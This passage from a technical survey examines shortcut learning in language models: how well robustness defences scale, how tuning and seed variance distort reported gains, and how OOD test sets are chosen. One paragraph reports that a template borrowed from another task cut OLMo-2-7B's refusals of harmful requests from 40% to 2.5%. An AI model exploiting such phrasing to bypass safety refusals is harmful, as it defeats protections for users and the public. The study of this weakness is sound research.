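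Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the prompted model's lead. A model fine-tuned on Amazon also learns Amazon's labelling rules, which may not suit other datasets. A "neutral" product review may mix praise and complaints, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion. A model that has seen only a few Amazon reviews is less tied to those rules. Yuan and colleagues also warn that text-davinci-003's pretraining data may have included the test data. Prompting didn't give every large model a lead, since LLaMA-7B, with the same kind of prompt, scored below fine-tuned T5-large on both SemEval and SST.

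These results date from 2020 to 2023, and today's models are far more capable. The results show that pretraining and prompting can improve transfer more than any training method in the previous sections, but they don't directly test whether a model has stopped using a particular shortcut.

### Shortcuts in models of up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. They took training and test pairs from papers published between 2020 and 2022. In 14 of these pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on its own test data and lost no more than three points on the new data, so a defence has little room to improve results on those tests.

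In sentiment analysis, the best model scored 94.5% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, only 2.1 points below its ordinary accuracy. In paraphrase identification, the best score on PAWS after training on QQP was 50.9%, 42.2 points below the same model's accuracy on QQP. BERT-base scored about 34% on PAWS, so scale helped, but always answering "different" would have scored around 70%.

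On HANS, the best models reached 98.9% on general word overlap but only about 71% on each of the two narrower kinds. (The paper also gives 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole, which must be an error, since the three parts are equally large and their best scores average 80.1%.) Larger models have learned to handle general word overlap, which includes sentences with swapped nouns, such as "The judge was paid by the actor". They still make errors on the other two kinds, perhaps because MNLI contains so few counterexamples of them.

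Better data helped more than a larger model here. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset built around difficult patterns in MNLI, the model's accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS, although it was only 78.3% on WANLI itself.

They also ran CheckList, a collection of small tests for basic skills such as handling negation or the order of events. Every model scored at least 89% on QQP, but each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests for duplicate questions. On seven tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5-11B.

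In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested one model, Flan-T5-11B, on contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every example right. With eight examples in the prompt, the model's consistency was far below its accuracy on the original examples in most tasks, though not in film-review sentiment. Asking it to reason step by step before answering did not raise its consistency on any dataset.

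Consistency overstates the problem somewhat. A model that gets 90% of examples right and errs at random would be consistent on only 81% of pairs, even if it used no shortcuts. Only the part of the gap between accuracy and consistency that exceeds what random errors would produce is evidence of shortcuts.

#### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Shortcuts in larger models can be harder to spot than a repeated word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models link a subject area to a sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the same structure as the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", so a model that relies on structure might answer "France" to both.

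One study fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Each subject area had its own sentence structure. The study then either changed the wording while keeping the structure, or put a pair from one area into another area's structure. The table shows the percentage of correct completions. "Own" means the structure used for that area in training.

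| Wording | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same type | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

Putting a pair into another area's structure lowered accuracy by 51 points at one billion parameters and 54 at 13 billion, so the larger model was no more robust. Replacing key words with antonyms barely changed accuracy if the structure stayed the same. But accuracy fell sharply with random words, so the models did not rely on structure alone.

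The experiment's design makes the shortcut hard to avoid. All the training sentences state only that two things are somehow related, so apart from the names, sentence structure may be the best clue to which relation is meant, which would make relying on it partly reasonable. The experiment shows that a model with 13 billion parameters will learn a link between structure and relation if the data contain one, but not how common such links are in ordinary data.

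Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, using prompts for classifying the sentiment of tweets. They classified a prompt as "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as "cross-domain" if it did not. When they replaced key words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with in-domain prompts and 36% with cross-domain ones, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. The sorting alone should produce some gap, because a prompt that worked will usually still work when reworded. The samples also seem to be tiny. The published sentiment scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick are all consistent with six to 16 prompts per score. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, since it is not known whether those models trained on the data in question.

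In a larger test of 1,000 harmful requests, OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of them as written, but only 2.5% after the researchers added a prompt template from a type of task whose training data contain no refusals. Mathematics templates often raised refusals instead, to as much as 78.5%. Familiar phrasing can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal, though not in a predictable direction. None of these experiments included reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

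#### Shortcuts that fine-tuning adds

A capable pretrained model can also learn a new shortcut. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in a training set. Their model classified 88% of the test reviews correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 51% on a test set where the marker appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews. Its existing ability to classify sentiment did not protect it, because the marker predicted every training label.

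*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) likewise separates biases that come from pretraining from those that fine-tuning introduces. Regularisers such as L2-SP and RecAdam keep a model close to its pretrained weights, so they may limit a shortcut learned in fine-tuning, such as the review marker, but they would also help preserve any shortcut learned in pretraining.

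### InterpoLL from BERT-base to T5-3B

Korakakis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a defence still works in larger models, by comparing InterpoLL with ERM on eight models. The averages below cover three challenge sets (HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric) and two transfer tasks from GLUE-X (RTE and MRPC). The first row combines their separate BERT-base results for the same five tests.

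| Model | Parameters | ERM | InterpoLL | Average gain | Gain on HANS | Gain on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 53.7 | 64.5 | 10.9 | 13.2 | 23.1 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 61.7 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 16.5 |
| XLNet-large | 340 million | 66.4 | 73.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 340 million | 68.1 | 74.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT2-medium | 350 million | 58.5 | 63.9 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
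| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 65.4 | 71.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT2-large | 750 million | 64.3 | 70.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 69.9 | 76.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 13.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 70.8 | 77.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 13.9 |

Among the eight larger models, the average gain stays between 5.4 and 6.7 points and doesn't shrink with size, but it is only a little over half the gain for BERT-base. Most of the drop from BERT-base comes from HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, where ordinary BERT-large already does much better than BERT-base. The gain on the two transfer tasks hardly changes, at 2.6 points for BERT-base and 2.8 for T5-3B.

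Applying InterpoLL to T5-large raised its average by 6.1 points, whereas moving from T5-large to T5-3B with ERM raised the average by 0.9.

PAWS again inflates the averages, contributing between a third and a little over half of each larger model's gain. Even T5-3B with InterpoLL scored only 65.1% on it, which is below what a constant answer would score if the test used the Quora pairs. The ERM baselines look sound. T5-3B's 51.2% on PAWS is close to the best score that Gupta and colleagues measured, and RoBERTa-large's 74.7% on HANS is within a point of the figure from the RoAST experiments. The comparison doesn't report variation between seeds, though, and InterpoLL is the only defence it tests, so it doesn't show whether Group DRO or a product of experts would also keep its gains.

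Group DRO's gains might not survive in larger models, because the method does little once a model has memorised its minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also stresses this weakness. Larger models memorise more easily, so they may need stronger regularisation or shorter training for Group DRO to help.

### Fine-tuning at seven billion parameters and above

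The evidence for larger models is limited, and the experiments differ from those on smaller models. Most use tasks other than sentiment analysis or paraphrase identification, and many train only a small part of the model.

#### Invariance penalties

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applied IRM and V-REx to LLaMA-2-7B. They had GPT-4.5 write each reasoning problem in four versions, one each for mathematics, medicine, law and science, and treated the four subjects as environments. The versions share the same logic but use different vocabulary, which is close to what IRM requires.

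The tests used four reasoning benchmarks, with new subjects or kinds of text as the out-of-distribution data. IRM beat plain fine-tuning by 2.4 to 4.0 points, and V-REx by 2.8 to 4.7. Part of this gain is a general improvement, because both methods also raised in-distribution accuracy by about two points on average.

The larger problem is the baseline. One of the paper's ablations, or tests with a component removed, averages the gradients from the four subjects and applies no invariance method at all. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so this should amount to ERM. These are the average OOD scores on the three benchmarks for which the paper reports the ablation:

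| Training | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5 |
| IRM | 68.7 |
| V-REx | 69.3 |
| Averaged gradients, no invariance method | 74.6 |
| The paper's own method | 78.8 |

The ablation beats plain fine-tuning by nine points, although both supposedly used the same data, and beats IRM and V-REx by more than five. Plain fine-tuning scored about the same as another ablation trained on a single subject. Until someone explains the nine-point gap, the results do not show that an invariance penalty improves on well-run ERM at this size.

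The remaining four points are also hard to credit to the paper's own method. To suppress weights on which the four subjects disagree, the method multiplies each entry of the average gradient by $e^{-\tau V}$, where $V$ is the variance of that entry across the subjects and $\tau=0.5$. But each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so if its gradient has a norm of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00024, $V$ is below one in a million, and the multiplier is practically 1. The multiplier would have almost no effect unless the program rescales the gradients in a way the paper doesn't mention.

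Work on images suggests another limit. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studied domain generalisation methods built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. After fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly perfect on pictures that CLIP had already matched closely with the right label, but could be close to zero on those it had matched poorly. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched pictures. If text models behave similarly, good results on a new domain may come mostly from pretraining.

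#### Low-rank updates

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank (the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix) is at most a chosen number $r$. This limit looks like a regulariser, and one might hope that it prevents the model from learning shortcuts.

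Sun and Troitskii tested that idea on CivilComments with three models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the gap between accuracy on majority and minority examples. At ranks from 16 to 256, LoRA never both narrowed this gap and matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The gap was sometimes smaller at low ranks, but only because the model had learned the task less well.

Their alternative is to fine-tune all the weights and simplify the change afterwards. For each matrix, they take the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and write it as a sum of independent components, ordered by size:

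$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

They then keep only the components with the largest $\sigma_i$ and add these back to the original weights. Across the three models and four datasets (CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and QQP), keeping between 5% and 20% of the components reduced the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction makes the gap only about three times smaller. On FEVER, the reduction for Qwen2.5-7B was 44%, which would turn a gap of 20 points into one of about 11.

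Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free because training needs no group labels, but they used the measured gaps to choose the best share of components for each model and dataset, which requires group labels. They suggest that shortcuts lie in the smaller components, but acknowledge that the method may partly work by moving the model back towards its original weights. A useful control would have been to shrink the whole update by a constant factor, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't compare the method with Group DRO or any other established defence.

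#### Preference training and KL penalties

The largest models in any of these experiments have 70 billion parameters. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in training data for Llama models of three sizes, from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The shortcut appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

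Shuieh and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from good and bad answers. Both score an answer relative to the model's starting point, which works somewhat like a KL penalty on drift. On school mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than plain fine-tuning at both levels of contamination. On questions about a document, plain fine-tuning often scored 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. More contamination sometimes coincided with slightly higher accuracy. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues describe that result as inconclusive.

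This comparison does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, because DPO and KTO also train on bad answers, which plain fine-tuning does not use. It also lacks an uncontaminated training set, which would show how well each method trains a model to do the task in the first place.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) comes closer to group DRO. It adapts DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback to perform well even if the prompts differ from those in training, and reports better results on OOD tasks. However, it targets general changes in the prompts rather than protecting a minority group from a known shortcut.

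#### Comparisons still missing

No published experiment seems to compare Group DRO, JTT, a product of experts or confidence regularisation with ERM on PAWS, HANS or CivilComments in fine-tuned models of at least seven billion parameters. InterpoLL appears to be untested above three billion parameters. The same is true of RoAST, RecAdam and LP-FT in transfer between sentiment datasets, where the gains were already below one point for RoBERTa-large.

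Many developers now only prompt a large model, so fine-tuning methods don't apply to their work. For those who do fine-tune, the most useful missing comparison would test one current model on the same new data in three forms: prompted with a few examples, fine-tuned with ERM, and fine-tuned with a defence. The BOSS results suggest that prompting could work better on unfamiliar sentiment data, but BOSS used different models for prompting and fine-tuning, so its results can't separate the effect of prompting from that of a better pretrained model.

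## How tuning and the choice of test change the result

Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, gained 9.9 points on HANS in the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, but Ravuru and Srivastava found it no better than ERM on natural language inference. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers choose a method's settings, how many times they train each model, and which data they test on.

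### Choosing the settings

Most methods have at least one setting to tune, such as IRM's penalty strength $\lambda$. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data, but in domain generalisation it isn't obvious where those data should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for image classification, to compare ERM with eight other algorithms under three rules for selecting settings. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

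Under the first rule for choosing settings, the developer holds out a fifth of each training domain and pools these examples for validation. This assumes that the test data will resemble the training data. Under the second, the developer leaves out one training domain at a time, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the training domains with those settings. This assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another. Under the third, the developer takes validation data from the test domain, which isn't possible when that domain is unknown.

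The table shows OOD accuracy in percent. In the coloured digits, colour is the shortcut. MMD is another method that matches features across domains.

| Source of validation data | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, IRM | Seven datasets, ERM | Seven datasets, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, pooled | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| One training domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
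| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. On the coloured digits, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points when the validation data come from the test domain, but the lead disappears when they come from the training domains. As in the example with two review sites, validation data from the training domains probably favour a model that uses the shortcut. If a paper tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains, IRM's lead would appear to be 18.2 points (70.2% against 52.0%).

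IRM also averages 69.2% over the seven datasets, slightly more than ERM, when both use the test domain for tuning. This lead comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 1.8 points less than ERM.

These are image results from 2020, so the ranking may not hold for text. The problem of selection also applies to text, however, and the gains in cross-domain sentiment analysis were just as small.

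#### What text studies do

Text studies follow no common rule for tuning. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes three tuning options much like DomainBed's and uses the original validation set, partly because tuning for every test separately required too much computation. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* tunes on in-distribution accuracy in new experiments but otherwise reuses settings that worked in earlier papers. If those papers tuned on OOD data, the reused settings give the same advantage. Grunenwald and colleagues chose IRM's $\lambda$ by OOD accuracy.

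Results with focal loss show how much tuning and the choice of test can matter. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with six values of $\gamma$, which controls how much focal loss reduces the weight of easy examples. At $\gamma=0$, focal loss is the same as ordinary training. The last two columns show scores on the part of HANS that tests general word overlap. All scores are averages over five runs.

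| $\gamma$ | MNLI | HANS | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.82 | 52.20 | 99.06 | 7.21 |
| 0.5 | 83.81 | 52.82 | 98.58 | 10.33 |
| 1 | 83.71 | 53.61 | 98.20 | 11.44 |
| 2 | 83.38 | 54.91 | 97.62 | 15.78 |
| 5 | 82.65 | 59.54 | 90.90 | 23.89 |
| 10 | 81.84 | 56.22 | 15.21 | 90.50 |

A researcher who chose $\gamma$ by accuracy on MNLI would pick 0 and report no gain, while one who used accuracy on HANS would pick 5 and report a gain of 7.3 points. At $\gamma=10$, the model has mostly switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other, but the overall HANS score of 56.22% does not show this.

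Even the 7.3-point gain depends on a weak baseline. The runs in the table stopped early, when the loss on MNLI validation data was lowest. Without early stopping, plain BERT reached 64.76% on HANS and the best focal loss model 65.22%. Training for longer therefore helped more than focal loss did, and cut the gain from focal loss to about half a point. This fits the finding by Tu and colleagues that accuracy on HANS keeps rising long after accuracy on MNLI has levelled off.

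In-distribution accuracy is a useful guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on some tasks but not others. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights. In sentiment analysis, OOD accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy. For models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as in-distribution accuracy increased. For models trained on Civil Comments and tested on the adversarially altered comments in AdvCivil, OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training source is therefore reasonable for sentiment analysis but can pick the wrong model for inference or toxicity detection.

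### Identical runs with different results

Even with fixed settings, two training runs can produce very different models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the classifier's initial random weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

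On HANS, the runs agreed closely on most kinds of example but not on non-entailed examples with general word overlap:

| Non-entailed HANS examples | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General word overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Continuous stretch of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Complete clause of the premise | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

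Accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66% across training runs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this, in which the runs that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

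Examples with general word overlap but no entailment make up a sixth of HANS, so the 50-point range between runs in that category could shift the overall score by about 8 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports a gain of 7.4 points on HANS from training with a helper model, and *CausalAPM* reports a gain of about 10. Comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one could produce a gain of that size without any defence.

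Such extremes are rare, however. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each model with ten seeds. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 1.51 points on HANS as a whole and 0.24 on MNLI. If two methods both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each score averages $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between them is

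$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=1.5$ and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores is 0.95 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gains of 7 to 13 points that Korakakis and colleagues measured over five seeds. But it could easily explain the order of Group DRO, DFR, confidence regularisation and JTT, which scored within 0.7 points of one another in the same comparison. For general word overlap without entailment, where the standard deviation is 12 points, the standard error with five runs is 7.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 72 runs per method.

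Random variation also makes tuning on the test data more misleading. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each gets one run, with scores varying by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 2.8 points above their true average, so a method tuned this way would seem to beat an equally good untuned baseline by nearly three points.

#### Why HANS is so unstable

HANS has 30,000 examples, which should make its scores precise. If the model's errors on them were independent, the standard deviation between runs could be at most 0.29 points. Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the variance of the accuracy into two parts. With $c_i=1$ if the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise,

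$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i\text{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\text{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\right]$$

The first sum can account for at most 4% of the variance measured on HANS. The rest comes from the second, because examples built from the same template tend to become right or wrong together. More sentences from the same templates would therefore hardly help, but more templates or training runs would.

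Zhou and colleagues also compared saved versions of each model from different points in training. Accuracy on MNLI was closely correlated with accuracy on SNLI (above 0.95), but both had low correlations with accuracy on most challenge sets. Validation accuracy on MNLI is therefore little help in choosing runs that do well on HANS.

Paraphrase identification has the same problem, at least with some models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, the collection of news sentence pairs. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Most of the variation for BERT-base comes from which sentences are in the test set, and the estimated standard deviation on unlimited new data is only 0.21 points. For BERT-large it is 2.08, so some of its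 runs would also do better than others on new data. A single run of BERT-large is therefore weak evidence for a gain of two or three points.

### Which datasets count as new

OOD test sets are often chosen because they are popular, and some are barely different from the training data. Yuan and colleagues used three rules to build the BOSS benchmark:

1. The training dataset should be large and varied.
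2. The test datasets should come from different sources and have low similarity to one another and to the training data.
3. Among the remaining candidates, the ones that cause the largest drop in accuracy come first.

One study measured the similarity between datasets using SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It averaged these lists over each dataset and compared the averages on a scale where identical datasets score 100. IMDb and SST, a common pair for training and testing, scored 84.62, which is unsurprising because both consist of film reviews. Good transfer between them is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar text.

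The next table shows how a T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews did on the other candidates. It scored 90.94% on Amazon itself.

| Test dataset | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 |

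The model would appear to transfer perfectly if tested only on IMDb, and hardly at all if tested only on DynaSent. IMDb's lack of neutral reviews explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because the model scored 89.25% on Yelp, which has three classes like DynaSent.

The similarity between datasets, as measured by SimCSE, doesn't predict the drop in accuracy either. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is, and its similarity to Yelp is 88.99, yet accuracy on Yelp and DynaSent differs by 42 points. SimCSE seems to measure how similar the texts' topics are, but DynaSent is hard because its makers looked for sentences that models get wrong.

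The third rule creates a bias. Yuan and colleagues picked the hard datasets by testing a fine-tuned T5-large, then used those datasets to compare fine-tuned T5 models with prompted ones. This favours datasets on which the fine-tuned model happens to do badly, so BOSS probably overstates the advantage of prompting.

The severity of the shift and the choice of network can also change rankings. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested ERM and more than 20 domain generalisation algorithms on digits with ten levels of added noise. The models that did best at the fourth level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at the fifth. With a small network, V-REx scored 90.1% at the fourth level and ERM 77.8%, but with a much larger one, V-REx scored 64.6% and ERM 97.4%. Noise is not a shortcut in the sense used for text, but the reversal is a reason not to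 rank methods on one model and one test.

### Do OOD scores reveal shortcuts?

Testing a model on a new, difficult dataset doesn't necessarily reveal whether it uses shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They took ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset and ranked them once by accuracy on an OOD dataset and once by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance on each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation data into examples where the shortcut works and examples where it doesn't, and calculated how much accuracy dropped between the two.

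They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. They then trained RoBERTa-large on each OOD dataset and tested whether it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, which would mean that the OOD dataset contains them too.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Average drop after training on this dataset |
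|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied most on SQuAD's shortcuts, with a performance drop about five times that of the model trained on SQuAD. The models trained on the other three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets also relied on some of these shortcuts. When an OOD dataset shares a shortcut with the training data, using that shortcut can raise a model's OOD score instead of lowering it.

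Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are a worse guide to a model's use of shortcuts than scores on SQuAD's own validation data. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that these two datasets mainly test whether a model can cope with their unusual formats. T5-large scored highest on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, although its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the model with the smallest drop. But sharing shortcuts doesn't always make a dataset a bad test, since the ranking of models on TriviaQA was the closest to the shortcut ranking.

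With only ten models, the differences between 0.70 and 0.81 mean little. The high values may also reflect general ability, because stronger models tend to score better on new data and rely less on shortcuts. The study covers only question answering, partly because researchers have documented too few shortcuts in other tasks to repeat it there.

### Testing for a shortcut by removing it

*UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, tests for shortcuts more directly, by editing them out of the text. The full procedure has five steps:

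1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. Another language model checks the programs. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second test on separate examples must confirm the association.
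3. The procedure looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. If the classifier doesn't predict the suggested label unusually often there, the cue is dropped.
4. GPT-4o edits the remaining examples to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The program from the first step confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
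5. The cue counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's average probability for the suggested label.

The last steps can rule out even a cue that is strongly associated with a label. In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. BERT used three other cues for "contradiction" that RoBERTa did not.

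The edits are fairly reliable, since 94 of 100 checked by hand preserved the correct label. But an edit can change more than the intended cue, and the procedure often removes several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each cue's effect. *UNMASK* also can't find shortcuts that a short program can't detect, such as writing style.

These limits apply to its finding that BERT used no shortcuts in sentiment analysis. Most of the candidate shortcuts were sentiment words, which are part of the task. Replacing one with a word of similar meaning should leave the prediction unchanged, and it did. The result comes from a single run and is weak evidence on whether BERT uses names like "Spielberg" or brands like "Pyrex" as shortcuts.

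Ravuru and Srivastava also used the detected cues as group labels for several defences. Their results reverse between tasks:

| BERT trained with | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| DFR | No gain over ERM | 71.8 |
| Reweighted product of experts | 65.0 | 64.7 |

On CivilComments, DFR slightly exceeded the 70.1% published for DFR with hand-labelled groups. It may have failed on natural language inference because the encoder had not yet learned to represent word order. BERT's baseline of 52.4% on HANS is ten points below the baseline in the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, where DFR worked well.

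The low baseline also affects how to interpret the 12.6-point gain from the product of experts. That gain brings BERT to 65.0%, almost exactly what Rajič and colleagues got from plain BERT without early stopping.

### What a comparison should report

- **How the authors chose the settings, for ERM as well as the new method.** On coloured digits, IRM led by 11.7 points or not at all, depending on the source of the validation data.
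- **How long the baseline trained.** Plain BERT scored 52% on HANS with early stopping and 65% without it.
- **The number of runs and the spread between them.** Identical runs ranged from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS.
- **Accuracy for each label.** With strong focal loss, BERT moved from nearly always answering "entailed" to mostly answering "not entailed", while its overall score rose by four points.
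- **Why the authors chose the test datasets.** The same Amazon model scored 92.69% on IMDb and 47.38% on DynaSent.
- **Results on more than one shortcut.** DFR was the best defence on CivilComments and brought no gain on HANS.
- **Evidence that the original model used the shortcut.** In MNLI, neither BERT nor RoBERTa used a cue that raised the odds of a label tenfold.
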